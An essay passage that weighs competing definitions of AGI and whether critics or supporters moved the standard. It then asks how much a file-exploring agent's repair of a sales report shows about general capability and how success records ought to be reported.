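### Who moved the goalposts

Supporters of AGI claims often accuse critics of raising the standard whenever AI meets it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes this accusation and says that several of Marcus's tasks describe superintelligence. But Forrester, a consultancy, sets an unusually low standard. The first stage in its definition, "competent AGI", works within a specific domain under close supervision, which would make it narrow AI as Pennachin and Goertzel used the term in 2007.

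Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue the opposite, that people have weakened the term. They say it originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, and that later definitions replaced this with benchmark scores or economically useful work. They have a good case about learning, because the 2007 list required a system to get better at new problems through experience, and many recent claims leave that out. They are less convincing about work, because Gubrud's 1997 definition, the earliest known, already included the ability to replace people in industry and war.

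The older hopes for AI, such as Minsky's machine that could grease a car, were more demanding than most current definitions. So the standard has fallen in some respects and risen in others, depending on the starting point. It is usually more useful to ask whether a particular person changed their standard after seeing the results. Marcus and Brundage wrote their list three years before the deadline, so anyone can check whether Marcus sticks to it. The LessWrong writer described in 2026 what he would probably have said in 2018, which is much easier to get wrong, even for someone honest.

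When definitions of AGI measure different things, better AI won't necessarily end the argument over whether AGI has arrived. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that in 2023 people largely agreed on what GPT-4 did but argued about whether it counted as general intelligence. This is a good reason to doubt Huxiu's suggestion that continued disagreement shows AGI hasn't arrived. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper also found that only definitions based on performance supported the claim that AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. One person did all the scoring, so others might rate some definitions differently.

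### What work in folders adds to the record

Repairing the sales report adds one success to the file-exploring agent's record. The fault was common and the folder was conventional, so practice would explain the success almost as well as flexibility would.

Tasks in a file system still have advantages over written exams as tests. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that long computer tasks require a model to keep pursuing a goal through many decisions, corrections and uses of tools. Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. An exam question ends with one answer, so it can't show whether a model would notice an early mistake and recover from it several steps later.

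A repaired folder is also harder to fake with good writing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig warn of the "Chauncey Gardiner effect", named after a film character whom everyone takes seriously because he looks and sounds the part. People tend to assume that a fluent answer comes from an intelligent source. The agent's explanation, however fluent, could not change whether the shop's total matched the bank's figures.

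After an agent has repaired 500 sales reports, repairing another is almost no evidence of breadth. Sorting out a folder of contracts, a badly kept photo archive or a set of records with invented rules would be much stronger evidence. The record of results should also include failures. If a company publishes 60 successful jobs, they might be all the jobs it tried, or the only successes in 400 attempts, a success rate of 15 percent. Every job should come from the same version of the agent, and the record should note any help people gave it.

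Even with an excellent record of this kind, the agent might just be very good with files. Testing it on more folders can't rule that out. The agent would also have to succeed at work that depends less on files, such as calming an angry customer on the phone or noticing that a supplier is about to go out of business.
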